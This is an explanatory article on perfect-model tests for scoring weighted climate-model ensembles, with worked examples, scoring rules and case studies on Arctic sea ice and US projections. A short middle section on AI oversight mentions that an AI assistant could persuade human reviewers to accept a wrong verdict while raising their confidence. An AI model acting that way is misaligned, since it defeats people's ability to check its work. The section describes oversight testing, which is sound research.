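# Testing ensemble methods by treating one model as the truth

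## Why some prediction methods cannot be checked directly

A model-as-truth test is a way to score a prediction method when the real outcome won't be known soon enough for the score to be useful. Researchers take one computer model out of a collection, treat its simulated past as if it were measured data, and check how well the method predicts that model's simulated future, which they already have. Climate scientists, who also call this a perfect-model test, use it on methods that combine dozens of simulations into one projection for 2050 or 2100. Researchers who study how people can supervise artificial intelligence run similar experiments, because they also need to score methods on questions whose answers they cannot look up.

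### Climate models and ensembles

A climate model is a program that divides the globe into cells and uses the equations of motion and thermodynamics to step the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice forward in time. According to *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), the cells have shrunk over successive generations of models from tens of degrees across to about a quarter of a degree, which is some 28 kilometres at the equator. Clouds form on smaller scales than that, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas. According to *Climate simulations* (Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues, 2022), each model makes its own assumptions about such processes. Two models run with the same future greenhouse gases therefore produce different amounts of warming. Scientists usually compare models by their climate sensitivity,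 the long-run global warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Taking climate model evaluation to the next level* (Eyring, Cox and colleagues, 2019) observed that the range of model estimates of climate sensitivity had not narrowed since the 1970s.

Since nobody knows which model is closest to the truth, researchers pool them. An ensemble is a set of simulations that researchers use together for one prediction. The simulations can come from different models or from one model started under slightly different conditions. The best-known source is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres run the same experiments and share the output in a public archive. Its fifth and sixth rounds (CMIP5 and CMIP6) supply most of the simulations in the studies that follow, and a seventh is under way. CMIP output has been central to the reports of the Intergovernmental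 Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

According to *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019), users of an ensemble hope that results on which the models agree are robust, and that the spread of the models approximates the probability of each outcome. CMIP ensures neither, because it collects models from whichever institutions have the money and interest to take part, rather than sampling them from a population of possible models. Climatologists call the result an "ensemble of opportunity". Some of its models are also related to one another, so they are not independent samples.

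Climate models resemble one another partly because modelling groups share literature, tuning data and sections of code. Boé (2018), in a study that Abramowitz and colleagues review, counted the components that models had in common and found that even one identical component brought their results measurably closer together. Averaging the models also suggests that they are related. The average usually matches observations better than any single model does, but Gavin (2018), in *Model Independence Day*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, notes that the gain stops after 10 or 15 models. If the models were independent and unbiased, adding more would keep improving the average.

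### Where the spread comes from

The projections in an ensemble differ for three reasons, which Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, separate by treating the total variance as a sum:

$$T = M + I + S$$

Here *S* is the spread due to emissions. Nobody knows how much greenhouse gas people will release, so centres run their models under several scenarios. Climatologists label these by radiative forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance, and in CMIP5 and CMIP6 the labels run from 2.6 to 8.5 watts per square metre. The scenarios have no probabilities attached. According to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from IAMC, the consortium of research groups that produce the scenarios, the highest scenario in the new set is lower than its predecessors, though warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100.

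*M* is the spread due to differences between models. *I* is internal variability, the changes that arise by chance within the climate system, such as a run of warm years in one ocean. A modelling centre can measure *I* by running the same model many times with the same emissions but slightly different starting conditions, because any differences between those runs arise by chance.

The balance between the three changes over time. Lehner and colleagues obtained the shares below for temperature in CMIP6, averaged over maps of the globe. The internal variability column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

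| Decade | Model differences | Scenario | Internal variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 40% | 2% | 58% |
| 2045–2054 | 65% | 26% | 9% |
| 2085–2094 | 45% | 54% | 1% |

Internal variability can account for most of the spread in rainfall projections for a small area. For winter precipitation near Seattle, it still accounts for over 70% of the spread at the end of the century.

These shares depend on being able to tell chance from model differences, which is hard with a single run per model. The usual approach fits a smooth curve to each run and counts deviations from the curve as chance. Lehner and colleagues tested it on many runs of one model, treating each run as though it came from a different model. They could measure the method's error only because they knew the true share of model differences was zero. The method still gave a share of about 10% of the total for global temperature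 around 2020, and between 10% and 50% at its largest for decadal temperature over the British Isles.

Of the three sources, researchers can hope to shrink only *M*. Emissions depend on human choices, and chance variation cannot be predicted once the influence of the system's starting point has faded, which takes a few years at most for the atmosphere.

### Adjusting the pool

For a long time the standard practice was "model democracy", in which every model counted equally and the plain average was the best estimate. CMIP6 made this harder to defend. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), a guest post by climate researchers, reports that 27% of CMIP6 models had a higher climate sensitivity than the most sensitive CMIP5 model, while evidence from observations and past climates pointed to a narrower range. The IPCC therefore combined the models with the observed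 temperature record and an independent estimate of sensitivity. Its projections for 2100 were 0.2 °C to 0.7 °C below the plain CMIP6 average, depending on the scenario.

Any method that uses measurements of the past to shift or narrow a projected range in this way is an observational constraint. Weighting is a common form of it: some models get more influence than others, according to their fit to observations and often also their distinctness from one another. Lehner and colleagues use a very simple version, which looks only at fit. If $x_{obs}$ is the observed global warming trend from 1981 to 2014 and $x_m$ is the trend in model *m*, then the model's weight is

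$$w_m = \frac{1}{x_{obs} + |x_m - x_{obs}|}$$

Suppose the observed trend were 0.2 °C per decade. A model that matched it would get a weight of 5, and a model that warmed at 0.3 °C per decade would get 3.3, two thirds as much. The formula uses this trend because models that warmed faster between 1981 and 2014 also tend to warm faster over the whole period to 2100, with a correlation of 0.53 in CMIP5 and 0.79 in CMIP6. Applying the formula to the real ensembles reduced the spread due to model differences, more so in CMIP6, and brought the CMIP5 and CMIP6 projections closer together.

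A relationship of that sort, found across an ensemble and then combined with a real measurement, is called an emergent constraint. Eyring and colleagues describe a study that used one based on the upward mixing of air in the lower tropical atmosphere. Every model with a climate sensitivity below 3 °C had less mixing than observed, so the researchers discounted such low values. Other emergent constraints on climate sensitivity gave different ranges.

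That disagreement shows the weakness of arguing from past fit alone, since measurements supported each constraint. A scheme that sets weights to match the observations will match them better than the plain average does. Eyring and colleagues remark that such gains are relatively simple to achieve, and that only a few studies had tested whether weighting also improves the results people want, usually projections for this century.

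Selecting or weighting models by skill may not improve a projection, for several reasons. Modellers develop their models against much the same observations, so two models can agree closely on today's climate and differ widely in climate sensitivity. A model can also fit well because one error cancels another, and the cancellation may not last as the planet warms. Sometimes the chosen measure of skill is unrelated to the quantity of interest. Gavin, writing about hundreds of papers that selected or weighted CMIP models, says that this relationship was seldom checked and that the adjusted projection nearly always came out close to the original. Ignoring how closely models are related can also make the result worse. Herger and colleagues, in a 2018 study that Abramowitz and colleagues cite, found that choosing members on performance alone can give a worse average than choosing them at random.

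Chance can also distort a comparison with observations. In the early 2000s the world warmed more slowly than the models did on average. Eyring and colleagues attribute this chiefly to internal variability in the tropical Pacific, together with moderate volcanic eruptions that the simulations had left out. Warming picked up again after 2014. Weighting models by how well they matched the slow years would have favoured slow-warming models, partly by chance.

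The measurements may be inaccurate. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) weights models by their consistency with the historical record, so models that run too warm get less weight. The paper acknowledges that the weights may inherit any systematic bias in the record, for instance from patchy coverage of ocean temperatures.

### Holding back part of the record

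Climate records provide little data for testing weights by setting them on earlier observations and scoring them on later ones. Forecasters in many fields use this test routinely, and it guards against the crudest overfitting. But Abramowitz and colleagues estimate that high-quality observations usually cover 60 years or fewer for most regional to global uses, so an even split leaves at most about 30 years on each side.

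For some purposes, the useful part of the record is even shorter. Aerosols, the fine particles from industry that mostly cool the planet, changed a good deal until the 1970s and masked part of the effect of greenhouse gases. Their global influence has been roughly constant since, so Lehner and colleagues start their trend in 1981. Splitting the 34 years from 1981 to 2014 in half leaves 17 years in each part, which is so short that chance variation in a single decade can determine which weights look best.

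A longer observational record would not entirely solve the problem, because the later part of the record resembles the earlier part more than either resembles 2090 under a high-emissions scenario. Abramowitz and colleagues warn that the forcing in both halves may not represent the projection period. A scheme could pass the split-record check because of a factor that matters only under mild forcing. Geological evidence records larger climate changes, but few researchers have used it to test weights. There is also only one Earth, so a method that gives a 90% range for the next 30 years can be compared with only one outcome, which is too few to show whether such ranges contain the outcome nine times in ten.

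The recent record is still useful. Schmidt and Hausfather, in *Hot models and assessed warming*, note that past climate models have generally done well at projecting temperatures in the years after their publication. That is good evidence about the models, but it doesn't show whether a given way of weighting them helps. Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *ClimateBench v2.0*, a proposed standard test for climate models, reserve all observations after 2015 for scoring. The CMIP6 historical simulations end in 2014, so the developers of those models could not have tuned them to what came next. In an idealised calculation, Watson-Parris and colleagues find that this decade already carries substantial information about warming by mid-century. They caution that it is short and dominated by a single decade of internal variability, and they treat agreement with it as necessary but not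 sufficient for trusting a projection.

### The same difficulty in AI oversight

People usually supervise an AI system by judging its answers, so the supervision is only as good as their judgement. A reviewer who cannot follow a long proof or audit a large program may approve a wrong answer because it looks right. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided. One such method gives the reviewer a second AI system that searches the first one's work for faults.

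On work that reviewers can verify, a laboratory can test whether the second system helps by counting their correct verdicts with and without it. On the work for which the laboratory wants the method, it has no correct verdicts to count against. Asking the reviewers doesn't solve this, since an assistant that talked them into an error would also leave them more confident. Results on checkable work are relevant, just as a climate model's fit to the past century is relevant to its predictions for the next, but the tasks that matter are harder by definition. Researchers in both fields therefore use a stand-in truth, which is anything treated as the right answer for the test, such as one climate model's withheld projection or an answer key that experts keep from the people doing the supervising.

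## How the test is run and scored

Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, set out the procedure for a model-as-truth test on an ensemble of 33 CMIP6 models. Other groups follow much the same steps:

1. Choose one model as the stand-in truth and remove it from the ensemble, including every run of it that began from slightly different conditions.
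2. Give the method the stand-in's historical output as if instruments had measured it. Brunner and colleagues used 1980 to 2014 for these pseudo-observations.
3. Apply the method to the remaining models, for instance by weighting them according to their fit to the pseudo-observations.
4. Predict the period of interest from the adjusted ensemble. Brunner and colleagues predicted the warming by 2041–2060 and by 2081–2100.
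5. Score the prediction against the stand-in's own output for that period, and score the unadjusted ensemble in the same way.
6. Start again with another model as the stand-in until every model has had a turn, then combine the scores.

The stand-in is removed from the ensemble first because it fits its own past perfectly. If it stayed, it would get the largest weight, and the method would do well just by reproducing the stand-in's own output. Near-duplicates of the stand-in cause a milder form of the same problem.

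The second step works only if the withheld part stays hidden. O'Reilly, Brunner and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing observational constraints on future European climate in an out-of-sample framework*, ran it as a blind test. They removed the names from 125 CMIP6 simulations, cut the data off at 2014 and posted the result online. Five research groups then applied their own observational constraints to each data set, and nobody compared the predictions with the withheld decades until the groups had finished. Because the groups didn't know which simulation they were working on, they could not tune their methods to its future.

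The fifth step supplies a baseline, because a score is hard to interpret without one. An average error of 0.4 K (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius) is good if the plain average of the models has an error of 0.7 K, and poor if that error is 0.2 K. For a weighting method, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend the equally weighted ensemble as the baseline. For a method that picks a subset of models, they suggest either the whole ensemble or a random subset of the same size.

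Herger and colleagues (2018) picked subsets of models whose average came closest to the 1956–2013 temperatures of the model treated as the truth. Subsets chosen to match the average temperature of that period also did well for 2013–2100. Subsets chosen to match the temperature trend fitted the past better, but the improvement did not carry over to the later period.

### Early uses

Räisänen and Palmer (2001), in *A probability and decision-model analysis of a multi-model ensemble of climate change*, were among the first to score climate projections this way. According to Benestad (2004), their work extended a 2000 study of seasonal forecasts by Palmer and colleagues. They treated 17 simulations from the second round of CMIP, all with the same gradual rise in carbon dioxide, as a probability forecast. The forecast gave the chance of events such as the 20 years around the doubling of carbon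 dioxide being at least 1 °C warmer than the present, or rainfall dropping by 10% or more. Räisänen and Palmer scored their forecasts by cross-verification, using the models' own results as the outcomes. The forecasts scored better for temperature than for rainfall, and Räisänen and Palmer described the scores as an upper estimate of the forecasts' quality.

Räisänen and Ruokolainen (2006), in *Probabilistic forecasts of near-term climate change based on a resampling ensemble technique*, applied the rotation to 21 models and called each stand-in a "pseudo-truth". A sample of 21 simulations is small for estimating a probability. If an event's true chance is 50%, the estimate is typically off by about 11 percentage points. They enlarged the sample by assuming that local changes depend only on how much the globe has warmed. The models warmed as much on average between 2051–2080 and 2086–2095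 as between 1971–2000 and 2011–2020, so the later pair of periods could supply extra examples of the earlier change. The enlarged sample had 420 values. The assumption is not exactly right, but in the rotation test the benefit of the larger sample outweighed the error.

That version weighted every model equally and did not use the stand-in's past, so it measured only how well a set of models could predict another model. Räisänen and Ruokolainen acknowledged that cross-verification tests only the sampling properties of a forecast method, and that biases in the models could still make the forecast of the real climate less accurate. If researchers also give the method pseudo-observations from the stand-in's past, they can test whether using past data improves its predictions. The examples of this fuller test that Abramowitz and colleagues cite date from 2015 onwards.

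### A worked example with four models

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand for an invented ensemble of four models.

| Model | Past warming (K) | Future warming (K) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| C | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| D | 1.2 | 2.8 |

Let $p_m$ be the past warming of model *m*, and $p_k$ the past warming of the stand-in *k*. The method gives model *m* the weight

$$w_m = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{p_m - p_k}{0.2}\right)^2\right]$$

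and predicts the weighted average of the remaining models' future warming. A model that matches the stand-in's past gets a weight of 1, and the weight shrinks quickly as the gap grows. The formula that Brunner and colleagues use has a similar term for fit, along with a second term that reduces the weight of models that resemble one another.

Suppose A is the truth. Its past warming was 0.6 K. B differs from that by 0.2 K and gets a weight of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. C differs by 0.4 K and gets $e^{-4}$, or 0.018, while D gets only 0.0001. B therefore has 95% of the total weight, and C has nearly all the rest. The weighted prediction is 1.91 K. A actually warms by 1.4 K, so the error is 0.51 K. The plain average of B, C and D is 2.27 K, an error of 0.87 K. The other three rounds work the same way.

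| Stand-in | Actual future (K) | Weighted prediction (K) | Error (K) | Equal-weight prediction (K) | Error (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1.91 | 0.51 | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| B | 1.9 | 1.78 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 2.1 | 2.33 | 0.23 | 2.03 | 0.07 |
| D | 2.8 | 2.09 | 0.71 | 1.80 | 1.00 |

Weighting helps when A, B or D is the truth and hurts when C is. C's past lies exactly halfway between B's and D's, so they each get 49% of the weight. But B's future warming is 0.2 K less than C's and D's is 0.7 K more, so the weighted average is too high. The plain average does better because it gives A the same weight as B and D, and A's low warming happens to offset D's high warming.

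The errors for A and D stay large under either scheme. When A is the truth, every remaining model warms by at least 1.9 K, so no set of weights could bring the average closer than 0.5 K to A's warming. The weighted prediction almost reaches that limit, as it does for D, where the smallest possible error is 0.7 K.

To combine the four rounds, researchers often use the root-mean-square error (RMSE). If $\hat{y}_k$ is the prediction for stand-in *k*, $y_k$ is the withheld outcome and *N* is the number of stand-ins, then

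$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_k - y_k)^2}$$

The RMSE falls by about a third, from 0.67 K with equal weights to 0.46 K with the method's weights. A high RMSE means that the central estimate is often wrong, though a few large misses can dominate the score because the formula squares each error. RMSE also ignores the range around the prediction, so two methods with the same central estimate get the same RMSE even if one gives a range of ±0.1 K and the other ±2 K.

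### Scoring a range of outcomes

Most climate tests also score the whole predicted distribution, because people who plan flood defences or water supplies need to know how likely the extremes are. They usually use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Räisänen and Ruokolainen build up from the simpler Brier score. If a forecast gives an event such as "warming exceeds 2 K" a probability *p*, the forecast's Brier score is $(p - o)^2$, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

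An equivalent formula is easier to calculate:

$$\text{CRPS} = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|$$

Here *y* is the outcome, *X* and *X′* are two independent draws from the predicted distribution, and *E* means the average over such draws. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, so an unsure forecaster has no reason to pretend to be certain. The two terms are balanced so that, on average, no forecast can beat the distribution the outcomes come from. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of a single value scores its absolute error.

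With A as the truth and equal weights, the predicted distribution puts a third of the probability on each of 1.9, 2.1 and 2.8 K. These values differ from the outcome of 1.4 K by 0.5, 0.7 and 1.4 K, or 0.87 K on average. Two random draws from the three values, with repeats allowed, differ by 0.40 K on average. The CRPS is the first average minus half the second, 0.87 − 0.20 = 0.67 K. Integrating the squared error in the forecast probability over all thresholds gives the same result. Thresholds between 1.4 and 1.9 K contribute 0.5 K, because the forecast gave a probability of 1 to warming above them and model A's warming was below them. The ranges from 1.9 to 2.1 K and from 2.1 to 2.8 K contribute 0.09 and 0.08 K.

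| Stand-in | CRPS, equal weights (K) | CRPS, weighted (K) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Weighting no longer does worse by this score when C is the truth. The weighted average is further from C than the plain average, but the weighted distribution puts nearly half its probability on B, which is only 0.2 K from C.

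The CRPS is sensitive to errors in both the centre and the width of a projection, but the score alone does not show which is wrong. O'Reilly and colleagues therefore reported it alongside other scores. In their projections of European summer temperatures, two of the five methods had a better CRPS almost entirely because their central estimate was more accurate. A third also gained from a change in its spread in northern and central Europe.

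Researchers often turn the CRPS into a skill score, which expresses the gain as a fraction of the baseline:

$$\text{CRPSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{CRPS}_{\text{method}}}{\text{CRPS}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The four-model example scores 0.19, a 19% improvement, compared with 32% when the same calculation uses the RMSE. The score depends on the baseline as much as on the method. The five groups in O'Reilly and colleagues' test started with different sets of older models, and the largest relative gains tended to come where the unadjusted projection was least accurate. A method can therefore have a high skill score and still give a worse prediction than another method that started from a better ensemble.

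The size of the ensemble also affects the CRPS. Räisänen and Ruokolainen show that if a forecast consists of *M* independent values, its expected score is

$$\text{CRPS}_M = \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)\text{CRPS}_\infty$$

where $\text{CRPS}_\infty$ is the score of an unlimited number of values from the same distribution. With 20 models the penalty is 5%, so even an unlimited sample could have lowered the score by only 4.8%. Their enlarged sample lowered it by 3.7% for temperature in 2011–2020, which was most of the available gain, and by 1.3% for 2071–2080. The formula also explains why a subset needs a baseline of its own size. Five models picked at random from 20 would be expected to score about 14% worse than all 20, since 1.2 divided by 1.05 is 1.14. A method that picks five models and merely equals the full ensemble has therefore chosen well.

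Researchers check the width of the prediction separately with the spread/error ratio. One common form divides the typical standard deviation of the predictions, $\sigma_k$, by the RMSE:

$$\text{spread/error} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sigma_k^2}}{\text{RMSE}}$$

A ratio below 1 means the predictions are overconfident, because the outcomes lie further from the centre than the spread implies, and a ratio above 1 means they are underconfident. In the example the ratio is 0.71 with equal weights and 0.67 with the method's weights, so weighting made the predictions slightly more overconfident, although it improved the central estimate. The overconfidence is much worse in the two rounds where A or D is the truth. In those rounds one model holds 95% of the weight and the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.05 K, while the errors are 0.51 and 0.71 K.

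With equal weights, the ratio of 0.71 depends only on the number of models, not on their temperatures. When every model in an ensemble takes a turn as the truth and *M* models remain each time, the ratio always equals $\sqrt{(M-1)/(M+1)}$, which is 0.71 for three remaining models and 0.97 for 32. An equally weighted ensemble of 33 models will therefore look almost perfectly calibrated in a leave-one-out test, even if the real climate lies outside the range of all of them. O'Reilly and colleagues note that substantial overconfidence cannot really occur in such tests. When they instead drew their stand-ins for the truth from newer models than the ones they adjusted, both the adjusted and the unadjusted projections of European summer temperature were mostly overconfident.

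A high ratio can be just as informative. O'Reilly and colleagues also pooled the five methods' projections. One method performed badly in the Mediterranean, which barely affected the pooled projection's average error but greatly increased its spread, pushing the ratio well above 1. The RMSE alone would not have shown this.

Interval coverage is a more direct check on stated ranges. It is the share of stand-ins whose withheld outcome falls inside the predicted range:

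$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[l_k \le y_k \le u_k\right]$$

Here $l_k$ and $u_k$ are the lower and upper ends of the range, and the bracketed term is 1 when the outcome lies between them and 0 otherwise. If a method's 90% ranges contain only 70% of the outcomes, they are too narrow. The four-model ensemble is too small for a useful estimate of coverage. The range from the lowest to the highest remaining model contains the outcome when B or C is treated as the truth and misses it when A or D is, so the coverage is 50% whatever the weights.

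Researchers can also check coverage against real measurements by counting places instead of models treated as the truth. Räisänen and Ruokolainen compared their forecast distributions with the observed warming between 1961–1990 and 1991–2000, and found that 8% of the land area fell outside the 5–95% range, compared with an expected 10%. Because neighbouring places warm together, the comparison provides far fewer independent checks than there are map cells.

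A method can achieve good coverage by predicting very wide ranges, so width matters as well. *Accounting for skill in trend, variability, and autocorrelation facilitates better multi-model projections* (Olson, An and colleagues, 2019) compared two weighting methods after setting both to have roughly the right coverage for 90% ranges. One method weighted models by their skill in trends alone, and the other also included their skill in year-to-year variability. For the change in Korean summer maximum temperatures, with 29 models taking turns as the truth, including variability shrank the average 90% range from 4.34 K to 3.23 K and the average error of the central estimate from 1.01 K to 0.88 K. In four of the five experiments that used only simulated data, the second method gave narrower ranges and smaller errors. The fifth, on an index of Atlantic Ocean circulation, showed no improvement.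 Because both methods had about the right coverage, the narrower ranges were a gain in precision when models stood in for the truth.

### Why every model takes a turn

A single round tests a method in only one possible world, and the result depends heavily on which model is treated as the truth. Weighting more than triples the error of the central estimate when C is the truth, but gives a 41% improvement when A is the truth.

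Results vary in the same way when the test uses real climate models. Brunner and colleagues also had 27 CMIP5 models take turns as the truth while the method weighted CMIP6 models. The median gain in CRPS was between 12% and 22%, depending on the period and the emissions scenario. In about 15% of cases, weighting made the prediction worse, by up to about 25%. The largest loss under high emissions at the end of the century came when the Japanese model MIROC-ESM was the truth. Its simulated past led the method to favour models that warm less, but MIROC-ESM then warmed more than the unweighted average. For some of the models used as the truth, weighting helped under one scenario and hurt under the other. Real observations could mislead the method in the same way, as Brunner and colleagues point out, and nobody can tell beforehand whether they will.

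The average over all rotations can also mislead, because a few unusual stand-ins may produce most of the gain. In the four-model example, the whole reduction in RMSE comes from A and D, the coolest and the warmest. If the researcher scored only the rounds with B and C as the truth, weighting would raise the RMSE from 0.15 K to 0.18 K. Brunner and colleagues also found that the largest gains often came from stand-ins far from the unweighted average. They doubt that the real climate is so extreme, partly because modellers develop and tune their models against observations. They therefore advise against choosing a method only for its average gain, and they looked at how badly each version did in its worst cases.

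## Using the test to set the weights

Every weighting method has settings that researchers cannot determine from measurements alone, such as how steeply to reduce a model's weight as its fit to the past gets worse. Researchers often choose these settings with the same test they use for scoring. They try several values, treat each model in turn as the truth, and keep the value that predicts best.

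### The weighting formula

Two papers from 2017 use almost the same formula. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, applied it to Arctic sea ice. Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti (2017), in *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, applied it to projections for a United States government report. The weight of model *i* is

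$$w_i = \frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}$$

Here $D_i$ is the distance between model *i* and the observations, and $S_{ij}$ is the distance between models *i* and *j*. Both are usually root-mean-square differences, summed over several diagnostics, which are features of the climate that researchers use to compare models, such as the map of average temperature. The researchers then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.

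The numerator measures performance and shrinks as a model moves away from the observations. The denominator counts how many times the ensemble repeats the model. A model with no close neighbours has a denominator of about 1, so its weight does not change. If two models are identical, $S_{ij}$ is zero, the denominator is 2 and each gets half the weight. Adding a copy of a model already in the ensemble therefore does not change the projection.

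Without the denominator, copies can dominate the result. In *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* (preprint, June 2026), Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson built a toy ensemble from one model and up to ten copies of another that fitted the data equally well. When they weighted by performance alone, the single model's share was one divided by the number of models in the ensemble, so with ten copies it got one eleventh of the weight instead of half.

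The denominator also has a weakness. If two groups improve their models independently, both models move closer to the real climate and so to each other, and the formula may discount them as if they were copies. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that, in their data, models were typically much farther from the observations than duplicates were from each other, and that their results barely depended on how strongly they discounted similar models.

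### The two widths

The constants $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_S$ are widths used to convert distances into weights. Researchers can set the similarity width $\sigma_S$ without a model-as-truth test because they already know that some models are related. Sanderson and colleagues adjusted it until models with no obvious relatives had an independence weight near 1 and each member of a family of *n* variants had about 1/*n*. At the value they chose, the unrelated model HadCM3 got 0.98 and the three variants from the Max Planck Institute got between 0.35 and 0.38. Four variants from a NASA institute got about 0.38 each, above the ideal of 0.25. Brunner and colleagues instead used several runs of the same model, which differ only by chance, to decide what counts as close.

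Nothing comparable is known in advance about the performance width $\sigma_D$, and this width matters more. Suppose one model lies 0.5 from the observations and another lies 1.0 away. With a width of 0.37, the closer model gets about 240 times the other's weight, but with a width of 0.57 it gets only 10 times the other's weight. Changing the width changes how much the models' weights differ but not how the models rank.

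Grusdt and colleagues explain why the width should not be estimated from the observations here, as a statistician would estimate the size of an error. The estimate would grow until the observations were reasonably likely under every model, and the weights would be nearly equal.

Knutti and colleagues therefore used the rotation and checked coverage. The procedure is:

1. Pick a trial value of $\sigma_D$.
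2. Run the rotation with that value, and in each round find the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the weighted models' futures.
3. Calculate the share of rounds in which the withheld future lies inside the range. For a 5–95% range it should be about 90%.
4. Repeat with other values of $\sigma_D$ and keep the smallest one for which the share reaches 90%.

The smallest value that passes the test gives the strongest weighting whose ranges still contain the truth as often as they should. Brunner and colleagues follow the same steps, but require the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles to contain 80% of the outcomes.

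Coverage is needed because the error of the central estimate often favours a width that is too small. The invented four-model ensemble from the previous section used a width of 0.2 K. Recalculating it with other widths gives:

| Width (K) | RMSE (K) | Spread/error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Equal weights | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The narrowest width gives the smallest error and the most overconfident predictions, because when A or D is treated as the truth, the prediction depends almost entirely on one model.

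A width that is too small can also make the results sensitive to the choice of data set, time period and models, which Knutti and colleagues list as signs that the weighting is too aggressive. A width that is too large does less harm, because the result approaches the plain average. But it loses information when some models are plainly unsuitable, as in the Arctic.

### Arctic sea ice

Some climate models have almost no September sea ice in the Arctic today, and others have more ice in 2100 than satellites observe now. Neither kind is much use for predicting when the ice will disappear. The usual remedy is to add only the change a model predicts to the observed state, but that fails here because a model with no ice left cannot lose any more.

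Knutti and colleagues used CMIP5 and older CMIP3 simulations under moderate-emissions scenarios. They measured each model's distance from the observations with four diagnostics covering 1980 to 2013: the average September ice extent, its trend, the map of average temperature in each month, and the map of year-to-year temperature variability. They included the temperature maps to reduce the chance that a model matched the ice record by luck.

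In the model-as-truth test, the predicted ice extent correlated strongly with the withheld extent. The correlation was highest for a small $\sigma_D$, which would also have matched the observed ice trend better and projected a faster decline. Knutti and colleagues instead used 0.37, the minimum set by the coverage check, because correlation isn't affected by constant errors or by the width of the predicted range. A method that always predicted a million square kilometres too little ice could still have a perfect correlation.

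This value depended on which models served as stand-ins. Some models had several runs or near-duplicates in the ensemble, which made the stand-in's future unrealistically easy to predict. When Knutti and colleagues kept only one model per institution, the width rose to 0.57 and the projected ranges became about 20% wider. They suggest that this width may be too cautious because it has to cover models with extreme behaviour. The test can therefore narrow the choice of width but not determine it.

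When weighted using real observations, the models suggested nearly ice-free Septembers by 2100, with a 5–95% range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres. The unweighted range was too wide to support a conclusion. The weighted models also warmed by up to 2 °C more over the central Arctic. Weighting on each diagnostic separately gave either little change or a faster loss of ice, so the direction of the result did not depend on one measure. The size of the change is less certain. Knutti and colleagues think natural variability may have caused part of the recent ice loss, in which case weights based only on the observed ice trend could exaggerate the effect of greenhouse gases.

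### Projections for the United States

Sanderson and colleagues needed weights for the Climate Science Special Report, which informed the fourth US National Climate Assessment. Several teams of authors would use the same weights for many different projections, so the method had to be simple and cautious. They compared CMIP5 models with observations over the contiguous United States and most of Canada, using 12 diagnostics from 1976 to 2005. These included temperature, rainfall, air pressure and humidity, and extremes such as the warmest day and the coldest night.

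They expressed $\sigma_D$ as a fraction of the distance between the observations and the best-fitting model, and ran three checks. The first measured how well the weighted average reproduced the observed climate. The error was smallest when $\sigma_D$ was about 0.4 of that distance, which is fairly strong weighting. This check used the same observations that had set the weights, so it could not show whether the weights would improve projections of the future.

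To find the best width for predicting change, Sanderson and colleagues ran a model-as-truth test, after removing each stand-in's close relatives from the ensemble. They predicted maps of the change in temperature and rainfall between 1980–2000 and 2080–2100 under the highest emissions scenario. The error was smallest at a width of about 0.7, where it was 9–10% lower than without performance weights. The best width for describing the present was much smaller, so tuning the weights only on the past would have favored the best-performing models too strongly.

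The last check was on the predicted range. On average, the withheld outcome should fall below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of the prediction in 20% of map cells. The share began to rise above 20% at widths under about 0.8. Sanderson and colleagues chose 0.8, giving up a little accuracy to lower the risk of ranges that were too narrow.

The choice had a modest effect on the projection, as their calculations of global warming by 2080–2100 for several widths show:

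| Width | Share of models holding 90% of the weight | Warming (K) |
|---|---|---|
| No performance weighting | – | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 3.7 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 3.45 |
| 0.1 | 5% (two models) | 4.1 |

The projected warming falls as the weighting gets stronger, then jumps above its starting point at 0.1 because the projection there depends almost entirely on two models. Such aggressive weighting also made predictions less accurate in the model-as-truth test.

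The performance and independence weights partly cancelled out because the models that fitted North America best also tended to have the most near-copies in CMIP5. One Max Planck model, for example, had a performance weight of 1.54 and an independence weight of 0.36, for a combined weight of 0.56. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the unweighted CMIP5 ensemble was already skill-weighted to some degree. They warn that this may not hold in later rounds, since a poor model could also have many copies.

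### Choosing what to weight on

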